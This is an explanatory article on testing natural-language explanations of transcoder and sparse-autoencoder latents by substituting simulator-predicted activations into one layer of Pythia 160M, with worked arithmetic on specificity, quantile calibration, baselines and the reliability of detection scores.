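# Testing interpretability explanations by rewriting parts of a transformer in natural language

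## What the test demands of an explanation

Automated interpretability uses one language model to write short English descriptions of the internal units of another. A unit is a single number inside the network that rises on some stretches of text and stays at or near zero on the rest. Its description, called an explanation, identifies the kind of text on which it rises. Researchers now produce such explanations by the million, but checking them is harder than producing them. In one strict check, a second language model receives only the explanation and the text and predicts how active the unit should be. This prediction then replaces the real number inside the network. If the explanation is good enough, the network should behave much as it did before.

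Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose ran this check on one layer of a small language model in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025). The rewrite harmed the model's next-word predictions about as much as replacing the rewritten part's output with zeros would have.

### Tokens, layers and latents

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token position it holds a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that list. Attention layers carry information from one position to another. Feedforward layers, also called MLPs, process the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability for every possible next token.

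Cross-entropy loss scores those probabilities. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text and measured in nats. A model that gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 20 has a loss of about 3 nats at that position, and halving the probability to 1 in 40 adds 0.69. The loss can also be used to test an approximation of a layer, by substituting it for the layer, running the same text again, and measuring how much the loss rises. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) measured the faithfulness of its approximations this way, and the rewriting experiment does the same.

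Most neurons in a feedforward layer are polysemantic, meaning that they are active on several unrelated kinds of text. This makes them poor units to explain, because a short description of one is either wrong or a list of unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better units. It is a separate network with one very wide hidden layer. It converts the model's activations at some point into a large set of new units, called latents, only a few of which are active on any one token, and then rebuilds the original activations from those few. Each latent has a fixed direction, and the reconstruction is the sum of the active latents' directions, each scaled by how active its latent is.

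A transcoder has the same shape and a different target. It takes the input of a feedforward layer and predicts the layer's output:

latents = ReLU(W₁ · input + b₁)

predicted output = W₂ · latents + b₂

Here W₁ and b₁ form the encoder, which determines how active each latent is, and the columns of W₂ are the directions. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and a penalty during training keeps most latents at zero. (Some versions simply keep the largest few values.) Since a transcoder maps the layer's input to its output, it can replace the layer. This mapping is harder to learn than an SAE's. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains that an SAE gets its target as input and only has to find a sparse code for it, whereas a transcoder must approximate the nonlinear map from the layer's input to the target. The extra difficulty doesn't seem to make the latents harder to interpret. Dunefsky and colleagues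 judged 50 latents of each type without knowing which was which, and found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder's and 38 of the SAE's.

### Writing an explanation and grading it

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) introduced the usual pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They run the model over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent is active. For each latent, they give Llama 3.1 70B, a mid-sized open model, 40 snippets of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked, and prompt it for a concise description of what the snippets have in common. This costs about $200 per million latents. They then score the descriptions.

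A hypothetical latent is active on the word "pitch" in writing about music, but not in writing about baseball or salesmanship. The pipeline might explain it as "the word 'pitch' in musical contexts". There are three common ways to grade this explanation.

Simulation scoring is the oldest of these methods. A language model, the simulator, takes the explanation and a passage, then predicts the latent's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. In "her pitch drifted flat", a good simulator would predict a high activation on "pitch" and zero on the other words.

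In detection scoring, the language model is given whole passages and must identify which ones activate the latent, but it doesn't have to find the word responsible. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the model judges whether the right ones are. In the example above, marking "pitch" would be correct and marking "drifted" would be wrong. Both methods are at least five times cheaper than simulation, and their scores agree with human ratings of explanations about as well. Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation with human scores of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

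Sensitivity is the share of active cases that the simulator (or scorer) predicts to be active, and specificity is the share of inactive cases that it predicts to be inactive. If a scorer predicts that the "pitch" latent is active on 90 of 100 passages that activate it and on 5 of 100 that do not, its sensitivity is 90%, its specificity is 95%, and the detection score is their average, 92.5%.

Broader wording makes an explanation more sensitive but less specific. "The word 'pitch'" would match every musical use, but also uses about baseball. Narrowing it to "the word 'pitch' when a singer is out of tune" would exclude baseball but miss passages about piano tuners. The choice of snippets also affects how broad the wording is. Paulo and colleagues got explanations with higher specificity and lower sensitivity when they used only the most strongly activating snippets. When they sampled the whole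 range of activation, the explanations were broader, sometimes too broad.

### Why replacement is the harder test

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports average scores of 80.9% on detection and 86.4% on fuzzing for a transcoder of the type used in the rewriting experiment. An SAE of the same size on the same small model averaged 70.2% and 74.6%. Guessing would score 50% on either test.

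But half the passages in such a sample activate the latent, and activations are much rarer in real text. The transcoder has 32,768 latents, of which 32 are active on any token, so an average latent is active on about one token in a thousand. If the "pitch" latent is average and the error rates from the invented example hold token by token, then over a million tokens the simulator would catch about 900 of roughly 1,000 activations and raise nearly 50,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right, would be under 2%.

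Replacement also requires a prediction for every latent at once, and all the errors go into the same sum. If specificity were 95% for every latent, about 1,600 latents would be wrongly active on each token, alongside about 29 that were rightly active. Paulo and Belrose do this calculation with 99% specificity and still get about 320 active latents, ten times the true number. Specificity would have to reach about 99.9% to bring the number of false activations down to the number of true ones.

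A sample of 100 inactive passages cannot measure that. An explanation with a true specificity of 97% will still make no errors on 100 such passages about one time in twenty. A perfect score for one latent is therefore weak evidence about the range that matters here, although an average over many latents is much stronger evidence.

The choice of inactive passages also matters. Passages drawn at random rarely contain the word "pitch", so they will rarely show that the explanation "the word 'pitch'" is too broad. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, acknowledged in a 2024 blog post on its own scoring methods that random counterexamples are weak evidence of precision. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 ways of grading explanations. They corrupted the correct answer, either by removing half of its labels or by adding surplus ones,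 and checked whether the grade dropped. Only five methods passed both tests. Sensitivity, which they call recall, failed when used on its own. In their example of a unit that is active on pictures of dogs and cats, the explanation "animal" gets the same perfect recall as "pet".

Simulation scoring is usually run on the passages that activate a unit most strongly plus a few random ones, which saves money but inflates the score. Oikarinen and colleagues found that this sampling fails their checks too. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) prefers detection scoring partly because it is unclear what population of text a simulation score describes.

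None of these scores accounts for how much a latent matters to the model, either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights, and in many settings the explanations scored about as well as those for trained models. A random network has learned nothing, so a high average score isn't by itself evidence that the explanations have captured something learned. Replacement does account for how much a latent matters, because the loss rises most where a wrong prediction disturbs the output most.

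The test is lenient in one respect, because it replaces only the encoder. The latents keep their directions, so the explanation has to predict when a latent is active and how strongly, but not how it affects the rest of the network. This doesn't help with every latent. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model produce words about reputation and has no simple description in terms of the preceding text. Its detection score was 0.6. "Promotes words about reputation" is a true and useful explanation of that latent, but a simulator could use it only by working out what the model was about to write next.

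### Forerunners

People wanted to turn networks into something readable before any of these scores existed. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) describes microscope AI, in which people train a model to predict, never let it act, and look inside it for knowledge to use in their own decisions. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) proposes searching directly for the readable object. In one version, this is a neural network with written notes on its parts, and the search adjusts the weights and notes together until people find the combination plausible and can use it to predict the data. Paulo and Belrose cite both as motivation. Neither scheme works well if the notes are too imprecise to use, and replacement is a way to measure how imprecise they are.

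Putting predicted activations back into a network goes back to the work that started automated interpretability with large language models. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In what they called ablation scoring, they ran the model with one neuron's activations replaced by the simulator's predictions and compared its next-token probabilities with the original ones. As a baseline they did the same with the neuron fixed at its average. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give the formula, which comes to this:

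ablation score = 1 − (change in output with simulated activations) ÷ (change in output with the average activation)

The test measures the change in output with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions, averaged over tokens and texts. A score of 1 means the swap leaves the output unchanged, and 0 means the explanation does no better than a constant.

Ablation scoring took a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation between simulated and true activations, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. OpenAI, where they worked, released explanations for all 307,200 neurons and reported that over 1,000 of them scored at least 0.8 by this measure, while the vast majority scored poorly. Even a high ablation score would have been a weaker result than a successful rewrite, because ablation scoring replaces only one neuron at a time.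 Every other neuron keeps its true value, so small errors from thousands of neurons can't accumulate.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these explanations, sampled from the best-scoring ones (0.8 or more). They wrote sentences using words that each explanation covered and collected other sentences that activated the neuron. Precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another. Within this sample, the original score was almost useless for telling better explanations from worse ones (a correlation of −0.1), though all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect.

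An explanation can score well and still be very inaccurate if the test passages rarely include the cases it gets wrong. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. "2001" is rare enough that it would almost never appear in the random five, so the mistake would go undetected.

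In their other experiment, they intervened on neurons' activations. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model continues with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, giving them the values they have when the prompt contains 2000 should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 explanations did about as well as neurons chosen at random, and far worse than neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words. No single neuron changed the model's answer in any task they tried.

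This test differs from replacement because it puts real activations into the network, whereas Paulo and Belrose put in predicted ones. A failure could mean that the explanation was wrong or that a single neuron was the wrong thing to explain. Huang and colleagues doubted that neurons were the right unit and that English was the right medium. For example, it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes the question mark. They suggested that a programming language might work better. Paulo and Belrose switched from neurons to latents but kept the explanations in English.

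## How to replace a layer with its explanations, step by step

Paulo and Belrose rewrote one feedforward layer, the sixth, of Pythia 160M, an open research model with 160 million parameters. They kept to a single layer because replacing even one with a transcoder, with no English involved, raises the loss, and they expected that rewriting every feedforward layer at once would make the model unusable. Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many points in its training, so the altered model can be compared with a copy that had seen less text. The comparison is rough because the loss on the test prompts doesn't fall steadily from one copy to the next.

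The procedure has five steps: train a transcoder, explain its latents, have a second model rate how well each explanation fits a token, convert the ratings into activations, and run Pythia with those activations in place of the real ones.

### Training the transcoder

The transcoder has one more term than the basic version:

f(x) = W₂ · TopK(W₁ · x + b₁) + W_skip · x + b₂

As before, x is the layer's input, W₁ and b₁ form the encoder, and the decoder, W₂, holds the latents' directions. TopK replaces ReLU. It keeps the 32 largest of the encoder's 32,768 scores and sets the rest to zero. W_skip · x is a skip connection, a linear shortcut from input to output, and b₂ is a constant vector.

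The explanations replace only the encoder, so W₂, W_skip and b₂ keep their trained values, and W_skip still receives the real x. The part of the layer's output that comes from the skip connection therefore doesn't depend on the explanations.

In the basic version, the penalty that keeps latents sparse also shrinks every positive activation toward zero, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) explains. TopK avoids that shrinkage and fixes the number of active latents, so the experimenter knows in advance how many predictions to keep. But TopK also makes latents harder to predict, because an explanation describes only the latent's own pattern, while the same score can rank in the top 32 on one token but not on another, depending on the other latents.

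According to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), transcoders sometimes reconstruct less accurately than SAEs, and the skip connection fixes this without lowering interpretability scores. But it complicates the comparison with zero ablation. If a simulator predicted that every latent was inactive, the transcoder would still output W_skip · x + b₂. Zero ablation removes those terms too, because it sets the layer's whole output to zero. Paulo and Belrose treat the two cases as the same baseline, but a replication should run them separately.

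The transcoder was trained on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile, the text collection Pythia was trained on, in batches of 64 sequences of 2,049 tokens. The loss was only the mean squared error between the transcoder's output and the layer's. W₂ and W_skip started at zero and b₂ at the layer's average output, so the untrained transcoder produced that average for every token.

### Explaining the latents and rating a token

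The explanations come from the pipeline that Paulo and colleagues built. They instruct the explainer to write a short description and not to list possible interpretations. That suits a person browsing latents, but a simulator would probably do better with a longer description that included exceptions and borderline cases. The snippets are also too short to show patterns that depend on earlier text. At the pipeline's price, explaining all 32,768 latents costs about $7.

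The next step covers one token per passage, unlike ordinary simulation scoring. Paulo and Belrose sampled chunks of text from the Pile and asked a simulator, the small open model Llama 3 8B Instruct, about only the last token of each. The simulator received the explanation and the chunk with its last token marked, so it had the same text that Pythia had processed at that point and nothing after it.

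The prompt calls for an integer from 0 (no relation to the explanation) to 9 (a strong relation). According to its instructions, most tokens should have no relation, a 1 should be more likely than a 2 and a 2 more likely than a 3, and only an exact match deserves a 9. The body of the paper describes the scale as zero to ten, but 0 to 9 is probably right, because the body also mentions the probability of "each of the ten numbers". The difference hardly matters, because the next step keeps only the order of the ratings.

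The prompt also includes the explanation's score, with an instruction for the simulator to be more certain when that score is high. This idea came from an earlier EleutherAI experiment on an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, a much larger model than Pythia. With Llama 3.1 8B as the simulator, adding the detection score to the prompt raised sensitivity from 42% to 57%. Switching to the 70B version without the score raised it only to 44%, so a small simulator is a reasonable choice for collecting millions of ratings.

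The simulator's single most likely answer would be a crude rating. Paulo and Belrose used the probability that Llama gives to each possible answer and took the average:

rating = 0 · p(0) + 1 · p(1) + … + 9 · p(9)

This separates a 0 given with high confidence from one given with low confidence. The next step has to rank the chunks, and whole-number ratings would leave thousands of them tied.

### Turning ratings into activations

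The ratings can't go into the network unchanged because far too many of them are high. Paulo and Belrose found that the simulator predicted high activations too often by multiple orders of magnitude. EleutherAI had earlier found the same problem on Gemma. Even when it counted only the latents that the simulator predicted to be active with more than 99.9% confidence, it got about 170 per token, while the true number was around 50.

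Quantile normalization corrects the ratings of each latent separately. It first finds the share of calibration texts on which the latent got the same rating or a lower one. It then looks up the activation that has the same share of tokens at or below it in the latent's true distribution:

activation = F_true⁻¹(F_pred(rating))

F_pred is the cumulative distribution of the simulator's ratings for that latent, and F_true⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution of its true activations. A rating at the 99.95th percentile becomes the true activation at the same percentile. Since an average latent is zero on about 99.9% of tokens, the lowest 99.9% of its ratings become zero, however high they were.

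scikit-learn's *sklearn.preprocessing.quantile_transform*, a ready-made function in a popular Python library, applies the same principle but maps values onto a uniform or normal distribution. It would be a poor choice here even with a further conversion. By default it describes a distribution with 1,000 points, so the whole active range of an average latent would fall at about the last one.

Normalization gives a latent the right number of activations, of the right sizes, but it can't correct the simulator's ranking of the texts. If the simulator rates the wrong texts highest, those texts get the activations.

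This step produces a predicted activation for every latent on the token. On average, about 32 of these are above zero per token, but one token might have 80 and another 5. TopK cuts the first to 32 but cannot add any to the second. The decoder then combines the remaining activations into a vector. Adding the skip connection and the constant to this vector gives the sum that replaces the layer's output.

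Llama rates only the last token of each chunk, so only that position can receive predicted activations. The later layers still receive the original activations from all earlier positions. A full rewrite would introduce errors at every position and pass them all to the later layers.

Each chunk yields one next-token loss, which Paulo and Belrose compared with the unmodified model's loss. They reported the median absolute difference, because a few chunks produce very large changes, and computed 95% confidence intervals by bootstrapping (recalculating the median on resampled chunks). A replication should also report the mean increase in loss, because a median can hide rare but severe damage and an absolute difference counts a chunk as damaged even if the swap lowered its loss.

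### One latent from rating to loss

The numbers in this example are invented. The latent's explanation is "the word 'pitch' in musical contexts", and the chunk ends with "the choir stopped because her pitch". Llama gives a probability of 0.1 to the rating 0, 0.1 to 5, 0.3 to 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.2 to 9. The average rating, weighted by probability, is 0.5 + 2.1 + 2.4 + 1.8 = 6.8.

Only three of the 10,000 calibration chunks have a rating above 6.8 for this latent, so 99.97% are at or below 6.8. In 10 million tokens of ordinary text, the latent was active 10,000 times, and 3,000 of those activations were above 3.1. This means 99.97% of all tokens are at or below 3.1, so the rating of 6.8 becomes an activation of 3.1.

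| End of the chunk | Rating | Rank among 10,000 | Predicted activation | True activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the choir stopped because her pitch" | 6.8 | 4th | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| "the umpire complained about the pitch" | 5.9 | 15th | 0 | 0 |
| "a cold flute has a lower pitch" | 5.5 | 22nd | 0 | 1.2 |

The latent is active on one token in a thousand, so only about the top ten ratings can stay above zero. This sets the false positive on baseball to zero, but it also zeroes the flute, where the latent is active. No other cut-off would get both right, because the simulator rated the baseball chunk higher than the flute.

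Suppose that 40 latents have a predicted activation above zero on the choir chunk, and this latent's is the twelfth largest. TopK drops the smallest eight. The decoder scales the "pitch" direction by 3.1 instead of the real encoder's 2.4, then adds the directions of the 31 other remaining latents, some of which should be inactive. The swap lowers the probability Pythia gives the next word, "drifted", from 5% to 4%, which raises the loss at this position from 3.00 to 3.22 nats.

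### Why the calibration is fragile

The two distributions in the formula come from samples of very different sizes. Computing true activations with the transcoder takes little compute, so Paulo and Belrose collected them over 10 million tokens. Each rating required a call to Llama, so they had only 10,000 ratings per latent.

An average latent is active on one in 1,024 tokens, so it has nearly 10,000 activations in 10 million tokens, about 10 in 10,000 chunks, and about one in 1,000 chunks. With 10,000 chunks, the cut-off between zero and active therefore depends on roughly the tenth-highest rating, and a few odd chunks can move it a long way. With 1,000 chunks, it depends on the highest rating, and more than a third of average latents wouldn't be active in the sample at all.

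The sizes of the activations also become less accurate. When 10,000 ratings cover 10 million tokens, each rating represents 1,000 tokens, or about a tenth of the latent's activations. The code could reasonably map the top rating to anything from the strongest activation to the thousandth strongest. If it treats that rating as the 100th percentile, it assigns it the largest activation of the 10 million tokens. Paulo and Belrose acknowledged this kind of bias and planned to try corrected estimators in a later draft, but suspected that noise in the small sample of ratings might matter more than the bias. With only 1,000 chunks, the normalized activations matched the true distribution less well and the loss was much worse.

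Explanations of rare latents are based on even less evidence. In an SAE with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 30% were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens. A latent that rare would have at most about a one-in-five chance of appearing in 10,000 chunks.

Paulo and Belrose also tried using the latents' true activations on the test chunks as the target distribution. This reduced the damage, but it gives the simulator information that no explanation contains. If a latent is never active on those chunks, its target is all zeros, so every false alarm for that latent disappears. The simulator still has to rank the chunks, but it no longer has to tell how often the latent is active in them.

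The paper doesn't say whether the calibration and test chunks are the same. Its total of 327 million predictions suggests that they are, because 32,768 latents times 10,000 chunks is 327.7 million, and a separate calibration set of equal size would have doubled that. If so, the normalizer was fitted to the same ratings it was then used to convert, and it would probably do worse on new text. The code is on the nl_simulations branch of the sae-auto-interp repository on GitHub, where anyone replicating the experiment can check this before comparing their numbers with the published ones.

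### What 327 million predictions rule out

Paulo and Belrose thought that 100,000 chunks would bring the normalized distribution close to the true one, but that would have taken 3.3 billion predictions. Matching the 10 million tokens used for the true distribution would take 328 billion. The number of predictions also rules out generating text of any substantial length with the rewritten model, since each new token needs another 32,768 calls to the simulator, or about 3.3 million for a hundred-token paragraph.

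You can diagnose the explanations with fewer simulator calls if you don't replace the encoder. For each text in its Gemma experiment, EleutherAI had the simulator rate all the active latents but only 1,000 randomly chosen inactive ones. Sampling this way would cut the number of calls on the Pythia transcoder by a factor of about 32. The sample is enough to estimate sensitivity and specificity, but not to compute a loss that includes every false positive, because the simulator never rates most of the inactive latents that might produce one.

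### Replacing only some of the latents

Replacing every latent gives a single loss figure and little information about where the damage comes from. Paulo and Belrose therefore also replaced only a fraction of the latents and left the others with their true activations. They replaced either the latents with the highest detection scores or a random selection. They scored each latent on 100 passages where it was active and 100 where it was not. At the prices Paulo and colleagues give for Llama 70B, scoring the whole transcoder this way would cost a little under $400.

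If detection scores measure how well an explanation can replace its latent, replacing high-scoring latents should do less damage than replacing random ones. But high-scoring latents might also be active less often or contribute less to the layer's output, in which case replacing them would do little harm even with bad explanations. Zeroing the same latents would control for this. The paper shows one zeroing result for each fraction and doesn't specify which latents were zeroed.

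The last variant applies the procedure to an SAE on the residual stream of the same layer, trained under the same conditions but without a skip connection. It tests whether the result is specific to transcoders. It is also a harsher test, because a transcoder replaces only what one feedforward layer adds to the residual stream and leaves the contributions of earlier layers unchanged, while the SAE reconstructs the whole stream at that position, so a wrong prediction can also damage information from earlier layers.

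The paper's text gives 1,000 test prompts for the SAE, but a figure caption gives 10,000 for both variants. If the smaller number is right and the calibration used the same prompts, the cut-off for an average SAE latent depended on a single rating.

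## What the 2025 experiment found and why the explanations failed

On the test prompts, the unmodified Pythia 160M had a loss of 3.19 ± 0.09 nats per token, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 24. Swapping in the transcoder with its true activations raised the loss to that of a copy trained on 25% of the data. When Paulo and Belrose replaced all of those activations with predictions from the explanations, the loss matched that of a copy trained on 10–15% of the data. Setting the layer's output to zero raised the loss by about the same amount, or very slightly more. A simulator that predicted zero for every latent, whatever the explanation, would have done almost as well.

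The SAE gave a similar result but had less room to get worse, because even with its true activations it already degraded the model as much as going back to about 10% of the training data.

In the partial rewrites, replacing the latents with the highest detection scores did slightly less damage than zeroing, while replacing a random selection did more. Quantile normalization gives each latent a realistic number of activations of realistic sizes, and skipping it made the results far worse. A full rewrite left Pythia about as good as a model that had barely been trained, and even a 20% replacement failed to preserve its performance.

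The one variant that did beat zeroing was calibrated to the latents' true activations on the test prompts, which would not be available in a real test. By chance, one average latent might be active on 4 of the 10,000 prompts and another on 16. Ordinary calibration gives each about 10 activations, while this variant gives the first 4 and the second 16.

Paulo and Belrose expected the two calibrations to converge with more prompts, and thought that with 100,000 prompts the ordinary one would also beat zeroing. The variant's unfair advantage shrinks as the sample grows, because chance variation is about 3 activations in 10 but only 10 in 100. But the results could also converge because the variant gets worse.

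### What the zeroing baseline removes

Paulo and Belrose describe the baseline variously as zeroing the layer's whole output, zeroing part of the transcoder, and predicting that every latent is inactive. These descriptions differ in whether they keep the skip connection.

The skip connection's contribution may be large. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found that a fixed linear map of a layer's input accounts for three quarters of what the layer adds to the residual stream. That study covers whole layers, including attention, and leaves out the Pythia models because their attention and feedforward parts run in parallel. If something similar holds for Pythia and the baseline removed the skip connection, the rewritten layer had a large advantage over the baseline but only matched it, so the predicted latents probably did net harm. If the baseline kept the skip connection, the predicted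 latents made almost no difference.

The tie is less certain because the loss statistic, a median absolute difference, doesn't distinguish increases in loss from decreases. A swap that raises the loss by 0.5 nats on half the prompts and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half scores 0.5, even though the mean loss hasn't changed. The paper also gives the same 3.19 ± 0.09 for a set of 1,000 prompts and a set of 10,000, but the uncertainty should be about three times smaller for the larger set. At least one of those figures is probably wrong.

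Zero is also an odd value to give a network, since later layers may never have received such an input in training. Researchers usually avoid this with mean ablation, which replaces the component's output with its average. The average is the constant guess with the lowest squared error, so it should be harder to beat than zero. But the two methods can give similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five attention heads most important for school mathematics problems from Llama 3.1 8B reduced performance on those problems by about 41% with zeros and 36% with averages, a difference within the error bars. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which also deals with attention heads, treats zeroing as the harsher method and reports more variable results with it.

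*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that both methods can push activations outside their normal range, so some of the damage may come from the strange input rather than the missing information. Its preferred method, counterfactual ablation, inserts activations that drive the model toward a wrong answer. On language tasks, this lowered accuracy by 19.6 points, compared with 6.2 for mean ablation. A falsely active latent is closer to counterfactual ablation because it adds wrong information to the residual stream, so a bad rewrite could plausibly do more harm than zeros.

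Some of the SAE variant's losses may come from how the SAE split up one direction, and better-written explanations wouldn't recover those losses. In the middle of Pythia 160M, a single direction accounts for 93% of the variance in the residual stream. Delisle and Tan (2026) found in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that TopK SAEs rebuild this direction from dozens of latents, whose components in other directions cancel out. Zeroing one of these latents appears to break the cancellation. When Delisle and Tan removed only the components outside the dominant direction, they reproduced 88–100% of the damage from zeroing the 50 most important latents in each of four models, including Pythia 160M. A wrong prediction for one such latent would also break the cancellation.

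### The false-alarm arithmetic

Paulo and Belrose attribute the failure mainly to low specificity. They measured an average of about 80%. With 32,736 latents inactive on any token, the number of false alarms is:

false alarms = 32,736 × (1 − specificity)

TopK then keeps 32 predictions. If the simulator flags all 32 active latents but ranks the flagged latents at random, the expected number of correct ones among those kept is:

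correct = 32 × 32 ÷ (32 + false alarms)

| Specificity | False alarms per token | Correct latents among the 32 kept |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6,547 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 327 | 3 |
| 99.9% | 33 | 16 |
| 99.99% | 3 | 29 |

This also explains why replacing 20% of the latents without calibration went so badly. At 80% specificity, that many latents produce about 1,300 false alarms.

Scores that look good in a small test are far too low here. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports average sensitivity and specificity of 88% or more for explanations of latents in crosscoders, which are related to SAEs. The test gave the judge 10 strongly activating tokens and 15 random ones per latent. In the Pythia transcoder, a specificity of 88% would produce about 3,900 false alarms per token.

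Assuming a random ranking is too pessimistic, because the ratings contain some information. Suppose instead that sensitivity and specificity are both 80% before calibration, and that the ratings of active and inactive cases follow two bell curves of equal width. Calibration raises the cut-off until the simulator predicts that the latent is active on about one token in 1,024, which is the correct rate. Specificity rises to 99.9%, but sensitivity falls to about 8%. The simulator then correctly identifies an average of 2.4 of the 32 latents active on a token. Paulo and Belrose describe the same trade-off without these numbers. They say the pipeline isn't specific enough before calibration or sensitive enough after it.

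By a rough calculation, the simulator would have to get more than half of the 32 kept latents right to beat zeroing. Assume that every active latent contributes a vector of length 1, that these vectors are perpendicular, and that k of the 32 kept latents are correct. Zeroing misses all 32 contributions, so its squared error is 32. The rewrite misses 32 − k contributions and adds 32 − k wrong ones, so its squared error is 2(32 − k). This is below 32 only if k is above 16, which takes a specificity of about 99.9% in the table. The real threshold is probably lower, because a simulator tends to confuse related latents, whose directions may be similar.

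Quantile normalization contributes to the problem because it gives predictions their full strength even when they are probably wrong. If every prediction were multiplied by a factor c, the squared error would be:

error = 32 − 2ck + 32c²

The error is lowest at c = k/32, where it equals 32 − k²/32. So in this simplified setting, a simulator that gets anything right can do better than predicting all zeros if its predictions are small enough. But with k = 2.4, the error falls only from 32 to 31.8. Better scaling could make a simulator that does worse than zeros do slightly better, but it would have to rank the texts better to recover much of the layer's output.

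### Separating the possible causes

The low specificity could come from explanations that are too vague, from an 8-billion-parameter simulator that applies them badly, or from latents that no short sentence describes. The calibration could then make the results worse. Each possibility can be tested with a control, but the 2025 paper includes only some of these controls.

| Control | What it tests | In the 2025 paper? |
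|---|---|---|
| Shuffle explanations among latents | Whether the right explanation matters | No |
| Give no explanation | What the simulator gets from the text alone | No |
| Use a stronger simulator | Whether Llama 3 8B was the bottleneck | No |
| Change the calibration | How much damage calibration adds | Yes, with two sample sizes, test-prompt targets and no calibration |
| Use the layer's mean output as baseline | Whether zero is too easy to beat | No |
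| Replace an SAE's latents | Whether the failure is specific to transcoders | Yes |

The tie with zeroing depends on the calibration. The variant calibrated to the test prompts beat the baseline using the same explanations and ratings.

Shuffling is the most informative of the missing controls. If shuffled explanations did as much damage as the right ones, the simulator would be getting nothing useful from them. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, ran this control on a different task, token-by-token simulation of 49 latents of GPT-2 small. The simulator was Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the one Paulo and Belrose used. Its correlation with the true activations was 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so a simulator of this size does use explanations.

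It also leaves some of their information unused, since a commercial decision model called Jev scored 0.331 on the same texts and explanations. That correlation is much better but still accounts for only about 11% of the variance, and half of the text windows in this test contained an activation. Using a larger model may not help much by itself. In EleutherAI's earlier Gemma experiment, moving from the 8B to the 70B version of Llama raised sensitivity by only two points.

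*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives direct evidence that the explanations are too broad. Its example is a latent that is active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the data, the explainer will probably leave out the condition. Language models turned a sample of the explanations into search patterns, and the matches were compared with the latents' activity. About half of the explanations were almost perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. The check was informal, but having half the explanations too broad is far too many for a test that sums the errors of 32,768 of them.

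The latents are harder to rule out. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, acknowledge that scores based on explanations make it hard to separate an explanation's quality from the latent's interpretability. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, propose a way to do this. Three language models explain each latent independently, and a person compares the explanations with 20 passages that activate it. The explainer is at fault if the passages share a pattern that the explanations miss, and the latent is at fault if the passages share no pattern and the explanations disagree.

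Kim and colleagues also look for pairs of latents that divide one concept arbitrarily. For example, two latents in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B are both active on tokens starting with "sta". If no rule separates two such latents, a simulator will rate both highly on the same words, and rewording their explanations cannot fix that. Sorting the Pythia latents this way and replacing each group separately would show how much of the loss better explanations could recover.

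### How far to trust detection scores

Latents with higher detection scores had higher sensitivity and specificity in the simulation, and so did latents with higher fuzzing scores. This is unsurprising, because detection and simulation are nearly the same task. But it suggests that detection scores, if they are stable, are a low-compute way to identify which latents are worth replacing.

Scores for individual latents may not be reliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring of about 250 latents of a Pythia 160M SAE, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. They report the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. A value of 1 means each latent always gets the same score, and values below 0.5 count as poor. For detection, the correlation was 0.82 when they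 paraphrased the explanations and 0.75 when they changed the explainer, but only 0.18 when they drew a new random sample of activating passages.

Detection was still the most stable of the four scores tested. For simulation scoring, a new draw gave −0.02. This instability did not show in the averages. Mean detection scores on four collections of text all lay between 0.655 and 0.688, but the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as often as chance would predict.

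Some of the top-scoring latents in the partial rewrite may have scored well by luck. Paulo and Belrose scored each latent on 200 passages, which should average out part of the noise, and rewriting the top-scoring latents did less damage than rewriting random ones. But anyone who repeats the partial rewrite should score the latents on two separate draws of passages and check that the same latents score highest on both.

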